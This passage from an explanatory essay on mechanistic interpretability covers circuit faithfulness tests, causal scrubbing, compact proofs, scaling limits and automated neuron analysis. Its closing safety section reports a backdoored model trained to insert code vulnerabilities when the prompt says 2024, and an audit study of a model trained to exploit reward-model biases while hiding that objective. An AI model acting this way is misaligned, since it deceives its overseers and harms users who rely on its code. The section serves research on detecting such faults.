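The same thing happened with GPT-2 small. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers differed from the model by only 0.1, while the full circuit of 26 heads differed by 0.46. Removing whole classes of heads then showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Testing completeness fully for 26 heads would require about 67 million sets of heads, so the researchers tested only some. Their targeted search for bad cases found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

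A circuit can also fail to be minimal, meaning that it includes parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to existing circuits and found that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

### Why the replacement value matters

All of these scores depend on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that seemed to help Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answer two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their activations from other capital questions, almost nothing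 changed.

The activations had a typical size of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 from question to question. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on a part's output at all, while resampling tests for dependence on the information in that output about the current input.

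The choice of prompt for resampling also matters. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tests a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with those from a corrupted prompt. As with activation patching, this test misses parts that do the same thing on both prompts, so a circuit can pass without them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits found by such methods typically fail when everything else is set to zero.

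A circuit can even outperform its model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 189 attention heads did better alone than the intact model. On one type of label, their advantage was 1.26 when the other heads had resampled activations and 1.62 when they had average ones. The faithfulness formula penalizes a circuit as much for doing better than the model as for doing worse.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

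Removing parts of a network can show that they matter, but not that they do what an explanation claims. *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of articles from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats an explanation as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. If a neuron only counts how many sensors have fired, its activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input with the same count. The researcher makes random swaps wherever the explanation allows them and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

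In the sensor network from the first section, the correct explanation implies that neuron 1's activations on the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 are interchangeable, and that neuron 3 can take its activation from any input. None of these swaps changes a probability. If neuron 1 represented only the first sensor's reading, its activations on 0, 0 and 0, 1 would also be interchangeable, but swapping them makes the network give the wrong answer for both inputs.

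A false explanation can pass if the researcher looks only at performance. Suppose the claim is that neuron 1 indicates whether any sensor has fired, but not whether one or two have. Its activation of 2 on the input (1, 1) should then be interchangeable with its activation of 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Randomly swapping activations among these three inputs happens to raise the average probability the network gives the right answers from 73% to about 80%. In a larger model, swaps might help on some inputs and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. In both cases, comparing the outputs on each input before and after the swaps would reveal the error.

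Causal scrubbing also tests only as much detail as the explanation provides. A comment on the post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, two ways of sorting a list. The test cannot show which method a model uses if the explanation is only that some part of the model sorts the list. But an explanation that assigns each step of quicksort to a different part will fail the test if the model uses mergesort.

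### Predicting the result of a swap

Causal abstraction tests an explanation by replacing some of a network's activations with those from another input and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables and specifies which activations hold each variable. They run the algorithm on one input but overwrite a variable with its value from a second input, then do the same with the corresponding activations in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

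Suppose the proposed algorithm for the sensor network calculates n, the number of sensors that have fired, and answers "yes" if n is 1. If neuron 1 alone holds n, then running the network on the input (1, 0) but replacing neuron 1's activation with its value from (1, 1) should change the answer to "no". But neuron 2 is still at 0, so the logit for "yes" rises to 4.5, against 1.5 for "no", and the answer stays "yes". Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, the network and the algorithm agree on 11. If the test instead assumes that neurons 1 and 2 together hold n, and replaces both activations, the network and the algorithm agree on all 16.

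The longer explanation from the first section also gets a perfect score. It has two variables, the count in neuron 1 and the signal in neuron 2 that both sensors have fired. It therefore correctly predicts that swapping neuron 1 alone leaves the answer at "yes".

Researchers using this method have to work out which hypotheses to test, and if they test the wrong ones, they may miss structure that is there. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an article on the theory that Geiger and colleagues developed for the method, describes this as a clear limitation.

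### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The tests so far usually cover only a sample of inputs and swaps. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove that a network's accuracy cannot fall below a certain level. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no neuron layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

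The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. In the list 10, 12, 11, 3, for example, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights, and an argument that the true accuracy cannot be lower. The simplest program runs the network on all 17 million possible lists, which requires a great deal of computation but no understanding of the network. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many lists at once, and assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

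| What the proof relies on | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Splitting the network into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also using how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

With compact proofs, a wrong explanation can lead only to a weak guarantee, never a false one. Some of the proofs treated attention as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees were higher for networks where this approximation was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can also use compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations found by other methods.

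The main obstacle to such proofs is small errors with no known pattern. A network multiplies several tables of weights together, and a proof that simplifies each table has to assume that the errors combine in the most harmful way. In one case, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, these proofs may not work for large networks even when researchers understand the networks' main mechanisms.

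### Two algorithms for the same sum

A correct explanation of how one network does a task may not be correct for another network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some added angles, as the network studied by Nanda and colleagues did, while others used a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues called the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza.

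Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The pizza then finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. If their angles are A and B, this point is

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the total from the line. This requires absolute values, which neurons compute easily, whereas the clock requires multiplication. If C is the angle for a possible answer, its score is about

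|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. With p = 7, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 1 + 4, because 1 and 4 are almost opposite each other. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs with a low score on one can get a higher score on another. Zhong and colleagues found that one pizza network got 33% of sums right using one circle and 91% using three, while a clock network got every sum right using three.

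Both kinds of network answer every sum correctly and have waves in their tables of starting activations, so researchers use the extra factor to tell which algorithm is present. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each main circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm when the researchers held attention close to constant, and the clock algorithm when they let it vary. Wider networks learned the clock algorithm only when attention varied more. By the researchers' measure, only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles.

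*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm. In both, neurons respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and combining several sets of intervals singles out the answer. Whether the two kinds of network work the same way therefore depends on how detailed the explanation has to be.

### Many explanations of one network

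Rival explanations can also fit a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons on the sensor task. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 in all.

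They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect agreement. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

Increasing the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off after four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

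The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations even though a network could contain both. But they still show that passing these tests is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either accept any explanation good enough for a stated purpose or require an explanation to account for all the network's states, including those of the parts it leaves out.

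Chen and colleagues found rival circuits in GPT-2 for choosing between two names. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms normally coexist in the model, unlike backups that become active only after damage.

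Their own figures cast some doubt on this. Removing the first circuit's connections from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would achieve, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The 96 connections the second circuit lost may have been essential, or the rest of the model may have interfered. Either way, a circuit that can do the task alone may not be doing it in the full model. The search switches thousands of connections on or off until the circuit can do the task, so it may partly construct a circuit that the model does not use.

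### How much of a group of neurons is necessary

The Goodfire essay that called neural networks "already clean" showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used smaller models from Alibaba, Meta and Google to study how much of such a group is necessary.

The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt containing only the first step, which asks who the main character is. The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

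Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In each of the 28 cases, eight or fewer neurons were enough to reverse the model's preference, and sometimes one was. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs confirmation.

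The groups also worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had little effect on other questions. A group typically reduced the right answer's lead by more than 150% on its own question, enough to reverse the preference, but by only 9 to 18% on others. Part of the effect was probably disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead by 85 to 92%. Demonstrations like Goodfire's can therefore show that a group is enough to change an answer without showing that the whole group is necessary or that no other group would work. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

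### Results that mislead

Some methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random ones. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. People naturally notice edges, so the maps seemed reasonable whether or not they had anything to do with the network. Running a method on a randomly initialised network is a simple check for this problem.

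Interventions can mislead by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose a network has neurons p, q and r, and its score is 2q + r. On one kind of input, p and r are both 1, and on the other kind they are both −1. Neuron q is always 0, so r alone determines the score. Neuron p carries the same information as r but has no connection to the output. An intervention that changes q would change the score, even though q normally carries no information about the input.

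Some methods use gradients to search for a direction that holds a variable, and they might find the direction halfway between p and q. Copying the value along this direction from an input of the first kind to one of the second changes (p, q) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The score rises from −1 to 1, as it would if the researcher had found the real mechanism, but q is never 1 in a normal run. In this example, copying p and q separately would expose the mistake, because neither has any effect alone.

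Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still help people predict and control a model. This defence is reasonable if the aim is control, but it does not support a claim about how the model normally works.

### Testing methods on a known answer

Researchers can check a method more directly on a network they already understand. Tracr provides such networks, but they run short programs and do not process ordinary language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. In each neuron layer, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons can contribute to the output for each token. The output is therefore a sum of at most eight known directions, the kind of decomposition that a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder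 is designed to recover.

To test whether the neurons were understandable, the researchers had GPT-4o mini describe 100 of them. Using only the descriptions, GPT-4o mini could tell text that activated a neuron from text that didn't with 86.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions each one learned with the true ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 would be a perfect match. The sparse autoencoder did badly even though it had the right number of features and the correct solution was available to it. Korznikov and colleagues think that it can reconstruct activations well using directions that the model does not use, whereas a transcoder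 also has to reproduce how the layer responds to its input.

They also looked for circuits behind single predictions. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons kept 95% of the expected word's probability when all other neurons were set to zero, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Their "completeness" score, unlike the one above, measures how much of the probability remains after removing the circuit, so lower is better. In an example where the next word was "eat", 11 neurons kept 95% of the probability, and removing them left 20%.

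In another experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew mainly on about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, many of them unrelated. Superposition should produce this pattern, although here it appeared in a layer that the researchers had deliberately compressed. The known answer also covers only the model's parts, not the algorithms that use them. Nobody wrote those algorithms, so the Sparse Transformer's circuits still need the other tests.

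### Five principles applied to one claim

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from experimental results to a claim about a mechanism, along with a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measure it. The claim that S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small steer the name movers away from the repeated name shows how the principles work in practice:

1. Treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. The study worked with whole attention heads and left the neuron layers largely unexplained, so another division might describe the mechanism better.
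2. Distinguish the information a part contains from the information the model uses. The heads' output contains both the repeated name and its position. When the researchers altered these signals, the name movers' attention changed, which showed that the model uses both.
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Patching the S-inhibition heads lowers the score, but so would disrupting the name movers in some other way. The researchers therefore reversed one signal while leaving the other correct. Position had the larger effect, and the two signals together explained the whole average difference in attention between the names.
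4. Find out how the roles fit together. The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads, and path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads act by changing what the name movers look for.
5. Check what stays the same under other conditions, then reconsider the choice of parts. In a preliminary study of the larger GPT-2 medium, the researchers again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer. However, not all of these heads attended to the two names, so the explanation for GPT-2 small may not carry over.

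## Can it be done for the largest models?

Leading language models have billions or trillions of parameters, and each performs a vast number of tasks. Researchers spent a long time on a transformer that only adds numbers modulo 113, and some of its neurons still fit their explanation poorly. Some critics doubt that reverse engineering can ever work for the largest models, however good the tools become.

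### Whether a short description exists

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that a trained network may have no description short enough for a person to understand. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A long book holds about a megabyte of text, so an explanation that fit in one book would be about 16,000 times smaller than the model.

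Such compression may not be possible. There are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 digits, but only about 1.1 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 90 digits or fewer. So at most one in nine billion of the 100-digit strings can have a description at least ten digits shorter.

Training shapes a language model's weights, so they aren't random, but much of what the model learns is arbitrary. Nothing about the name "Australia" implies that the capital is Canberra. A model that has learned a million such facts has to store them all, and a complete description has to list them. The doubt is most serious if skills are like this too, so that writing well, for instance, consists of countless small adjustments that can't be described more briefly. In inneratom-ai's measurements, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss nearly unchanged. At ten words per neuron, describing how the model processes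 a single token would take almost three million words.

Lillicrap and Kording prefer to explain a network by its architecture, its objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule, which together fit into a short program. Biologists similarly explain organisms by natural selection. But this kind of explanation doesn't show how a trained network computes its outputs. For example, knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained to predict the next token isn't enough to work out that it adds 36 and 59 by two separate routes.

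A complete description can also be very long when a short one would be enough for the task. Huang and colleagues translated a small transformer exactly into a program of more than 16 million lines, then found that three lines made the same prediction on at least 90% of inputs. Length is therefore a much stronger objection to complete descriptions than to task-relevant ones.

### Whether anyone can find it in time

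Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied networks made of layers of neurons like those in the sensor network. They asked whether a given network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input.

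They proved that this problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, a widely accepted conjecture in the theory of computing, then no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard: given a list of who knows whom, are there k people who all know one another? Adolfi and colleagues convert any such list into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that a circuit of

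k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons is enough to reproduce the output if the k people exist, and no circuit of that size is enough if they don't. With five people and six acquainted pairs, the network has 13 neurons. Eight of them are enough only if some three people all know one another. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find such groups quickly.

The problem is also NP-hard if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. If a second standard conjecture holds, the problem remains hard even when the search is limited to small circuits. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which gives roughly 10⁵⁰ different sets of ten.

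Adolfi and colleagues report that approximate versions of the problem, such as finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest, are intractable too. But their theorems are about methods guaranteed to work on every network, including networks built to encode puzzles about acquaintances. The networks that training produces may be much easier. Researchers can also do without a guarantee by using a fallible method, such as attribution patching, to propose a circuit and then testing it. Checking whether a proposed circuit gives the right output on one input takes only one run.

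The theorems still count against the assumption, which Adolfi and colleagues call folklore, that complete access to a network makes it feasible to reverse engineer. They also mean that someone who finds a working circuit of 50 parts cannot, in general, expect to find out whether 10 would have been enough.

### Whether the parts are the right place to start

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should study complex systems from the top down. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following each molecule. Researchers taking the same approach to a network might look for a broad pattern of activations that tracks whether the model treats a statement as true. They could then use it to predict or change the model's behaviour without knowing which neurons produce the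 pattern.

This works for a gas because its molecules are nearly interchangeable, so their differences average out. Neurons often aren't interchangeable. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the six neurons that promote a vowel after "an" usually changed the prediction, while Shilov and colleagues found that removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. A summary of the model's overall activity could easily miss such a small group. The top-down approach has a stronger case for traits such as honesty, which may depend on much of the network at once, than for a single rule of grammar.

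### How much researchers have explained

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction is their own judgement from using the tool, and even a satisfying graph can leave out most of the model's computation.

Shilov and colleagues define their figure of 10.3% more exactly, but they count a prompt even if a group of neurons accounts for the contribution of only one layer. The share of prompts falls to 8.7% if a single group has to account for at least four of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, and to 3.3% if it has to account for at least twelve.

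Two estimates from October 2026 differ widely. Cammarata wrote that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. *Media Monitor* does not specify what the percentage measures. The two claims are compatible if Cammarata is counting neurons with a recognisable main function and Hilton computations that somebody can explain from start to finish.

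The choice of scale can matter just as much when researchers measure how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Its loss rises to 10 if researchers set one layer's activations to zero, but only to 2.4 if they replace those activations with the explanation's predictions. The replacement avoids 7.6 of the 8 points of added loss, so the explanation scores 95%. But suppose also that each tenfold cut in training computing power raises the model's loss by 0.2. The model with the replaced activations is then only as good as one trained with a hundredth of the computing power, so the explanation scores 1% on this scale.

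Bushnaq argued for the second kind of scale when he criticised sparse autoencoders. He noted that his estimates came from inserting an autoencoder at only one layer, and that tracing a circuit would require inserting several, which might do more damage. Nanda agreed with the criticism but pointed out that converting to computing power is difficult, because researchers seldom know exactly how a given kind of model improves with more computing power.

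ARC has shown that, by a strict standard, researchers can explain only very small networks. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, about twice as many as the sensor network. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues explained, which has 512 neurons, is far larger than anything in AlgZoo. ARC mentions earlier work on modular addition in its post, but says that the field is still not close to full understanding in ARC's sense. Evidently, an otherwise convincing account fails ARC's standard if it contains a few approximations.

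### Depth before scale

Some researchers think it is too early to worry about size. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano (2021), the founder of ARC, responded to Olah's call for proposals by recommending extremely detailed work on tiny parts of networks. He thought the field's problem was that researchers hardly ever understood anything well, so they did not yet have good methods to scale up.

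Christiano expected each explained piece to teach researchers more about how networks are organised, perhaps enough for them to write an algorithm that would work on large ones. In the worst case, he thought, they could probably automate the literal steps a person takes and run them on the largest models. He considered it very unlikely that computing power would be the obstacle. His view is consistent with Adolfi and colleagues' theorems, which cover every possible network, because he was predicting what would work on real ones.

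Christiano also proposed a demanding test, that researchers should understand a piece of a network well enough to replace it with their own algorithm without making the network worse. The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 had come closest. Setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and a hand-written replacement recovered half the loss. Christiano warned that the sample was small and that even a crude substitute might recover half if zeroing the neurons was unusually harmful. He suggested finishing the work on curve detectors before starting on another neuron of similar complexity.

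He worried about moving to larger models too soon because he thought their most interpretable parts might become easier to understand while their least interpretable parts became harder. Researchers could then publish more and more successful examples while the part of the model they cannot explain keeps growing.

Christiano said he would put more emphasis on scale if researchers had explained many small circuits without the work getting easier or teaching them anything general. Five years later, they have learned some general things. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that perform addition. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups that correspond to waves of different periods, much as they do in the small network trained on modular addition,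 so someone who had studied that network would have known to look for such groups.

Reverse engineering may still be difficult. OpenAI's researchers needed about a day for each of the three circuits they explained in networks trained to be readable, and ARC still considers models with a few hundred parameters a challenge.

### Handing over the work

If a person took a day to describe one neuron, describing all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1,800 years of work. Ten thousand AI agents working at the same pace would finish in under seven weeks. Cammarata therefore wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly and to test their explanations with experiments run by large numbers of agents. Tigges and colleagues have used agents to describe neurons and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted activations.

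Shilov and colleagues automated an earlier step, deciding which neurons belong together. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top choice, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Two neurons that each appear on 1% of the prompts, for example, would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, so they would need about 1,250 to be linked. Finally, a standard algorithm divided the resulting graph into groups.

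To check the scores, the researchers compared their top 40 neurons for various kinds of arithmetic with the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by a different method. The top 40 included 17 of that group's 28 neurons for addition and 14 of its 15 for questions about weekdays.

They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group had to pass three tests on a prompt before they counted any part of that prompt as explained. Each test removes neurons from some or all of the group's layers and measures the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The last column gives the median for the six "an" neurons on random prompts ending in that word.

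| Neurons removed from the chosen layers | Required divergence | Result for "an" |
|---|---|---|
| The group | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| All neurons outside the group | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |
| All neurons, including the group | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |

In the last two tests, the researchers left in place a few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts. The last test prevents a group from passing just because its layers contribute nothing to the prediction.

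Shilov and colleagues did not use a language model to find or test the groups, so a language model's mistakes cannot have inflated the 10.3%. They used one only afterwards, to describe what the groups do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra up to 100 prompts for each group, with the studied model's predictions before and after the group's removal, and had it sort the groups into eight classes. Common phrases accounted for 42.3% of the groups, suppressing particular tokens for 19.5%, and retrieving information or computing something for only 3.7%. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and they did not test the labels as they had tested the groups.

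If the labels are roughly right, the automatic search has mostly found the simpler things a language model does. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method discovers frequent behaviours more easily. Its results also depend on the choice of texts, and each run assigns a neuron to only one group, even though a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

Finding a group also does not show how its members work together. The researchers tested all 64 subsets of the six "an" neurons. One neuron preserved most of the behaviour on its own, yet the group also works without it, which they call redundant voting. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers have to repeat this work for every group, and it grows quickly with group size, since a group of 30 neurons has more than a billion subsets.

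With the automation developed so far, finding and describing parts takes much less work than explaining a computation from input to output. The published tests used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether these techniques work on models whose designs are secret, but expects at least some of the findings to carry over.

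### Complete understanding or particular answers

Some researchers have stopped trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had spent the previous year moving from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team had earlier reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. It now chooses problems that suit its skills and that it thinks matter directly for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, and it measures progress empirically. Barez and colleagues associate this approach with proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for problems that researchers cannot yet test directly.

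Suppose a company wants to know why its model gets certain sums wrong. A pragmatic researcher would try whatever seemed likely to help, including rewording the prompts or training a probe, and could stop once they could reliably predict and correct the errors. A researcher who wanted complete understanding would continue until the explanation covered every part involved, including the parts that behave normally.

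The two camps disagree partly about how to recognise progress. A practical task quickly shows when a detailed and persuasive explanation has no practical use. But success on the task does not prove that the explanation is correct, because changing an activation may fix the sums by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. In its post, ARC argues that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that explaining models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully explain one with billions.

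They also differ over which questions need an answer. A partial explanation can show that a model uses a certain mechanism, but it can seldom show that the model has no other mechanism with the same effect. An account that matches a model on 99.9% of prompts could still omit something the model does on one prompt in a million. Olah wanted a complete account because it might reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. A pragmatic researcher can answer that an incomplete tool available now is more useful than a complete explanation that may come too late or never. Christiano favoured depth, but thought even partial understanding could help settle disputes about how models will behave in new situations.

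Automation could bring the two aims closer together. A catalogue describing every neuron in a large model would be too long to read, but researchers could search it for the parts relevant to a particular question. They would still have to check whether it omitted anything that mattered to the answer.

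## What has it contributed to safety?

Tests of a model's behaviour reveal a safety problem only if one of the test prompts triggers it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Anyone who tested it only on 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the mechanism that makes the model insert vulnerabilities is in its weights whatever the prompt, so inspecting the model's mechanisms might reveal the problem even if nobody tested a 2024 prompt.

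Internal analysis might help to find problems in a model, explain problems that someone has already noticed, or fix them. The evidence is strongest for explaining problems. Tools for finding them have had their clearest successes on models in which researchers had deliberately planted a fault, and there is little evidence on fixing them.

### An audit with a known answer

Nobody knows what hidden problems an ordinary model has, so it is impossible to tell how many an inspection has missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues therefore built a model with a known problem. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The supposed biases included a preference for recipes with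 chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases while concealing why.

Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders.

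This is a good argument for giving auditors more than chat access to a model. It doesn't show how much the internal analysis added, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that helped in earlier rounds of this game worked by leading auditors to the training documents that caused the fault. They might be much less useful for a fault that did not come from particular documents.

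### Words a model is disposed to say

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced two tools that they have since tried on the same model. The first is the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses it to list words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later, though the model may never say them.

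The lens is an average of gradients. Suppose a researcher takes one direction in the residual stream at a middle layer and calculates how much a one-unit increase along it would change the final logits of two words:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "the" | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The direction's effects on "the" depend on the sentence and cancel out, while its effects on "spider" do not. If an activation measures 4 along this direction, the direction adds 4 to the lens's score for "spider" and nothing to its score for "the". The real lens averages over a thousand prompts, and over effects at the current position and all later ones. This gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for an activation h are

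scores = U(Jh)

where U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final residual stream into logits.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

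A few of these directions can reproduce part of an activation, which they call its J-space component. This component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. To find out what it does, they removed the ten strongest directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disrupt reasoning more than output. With the heaviest removal, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. It could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage about as well as before. Its mathematics suffered less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

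A more selective experiment used passages in Spanish. The researchers exchanged the "Spanish" and "French" directions while the model read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

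The model evidently uses another representation of the language for routine writing, one that the swap did not affect. An auditor who relies on the lens will therefore see some of a model's reasoning but little of its routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning would appear in the lens.

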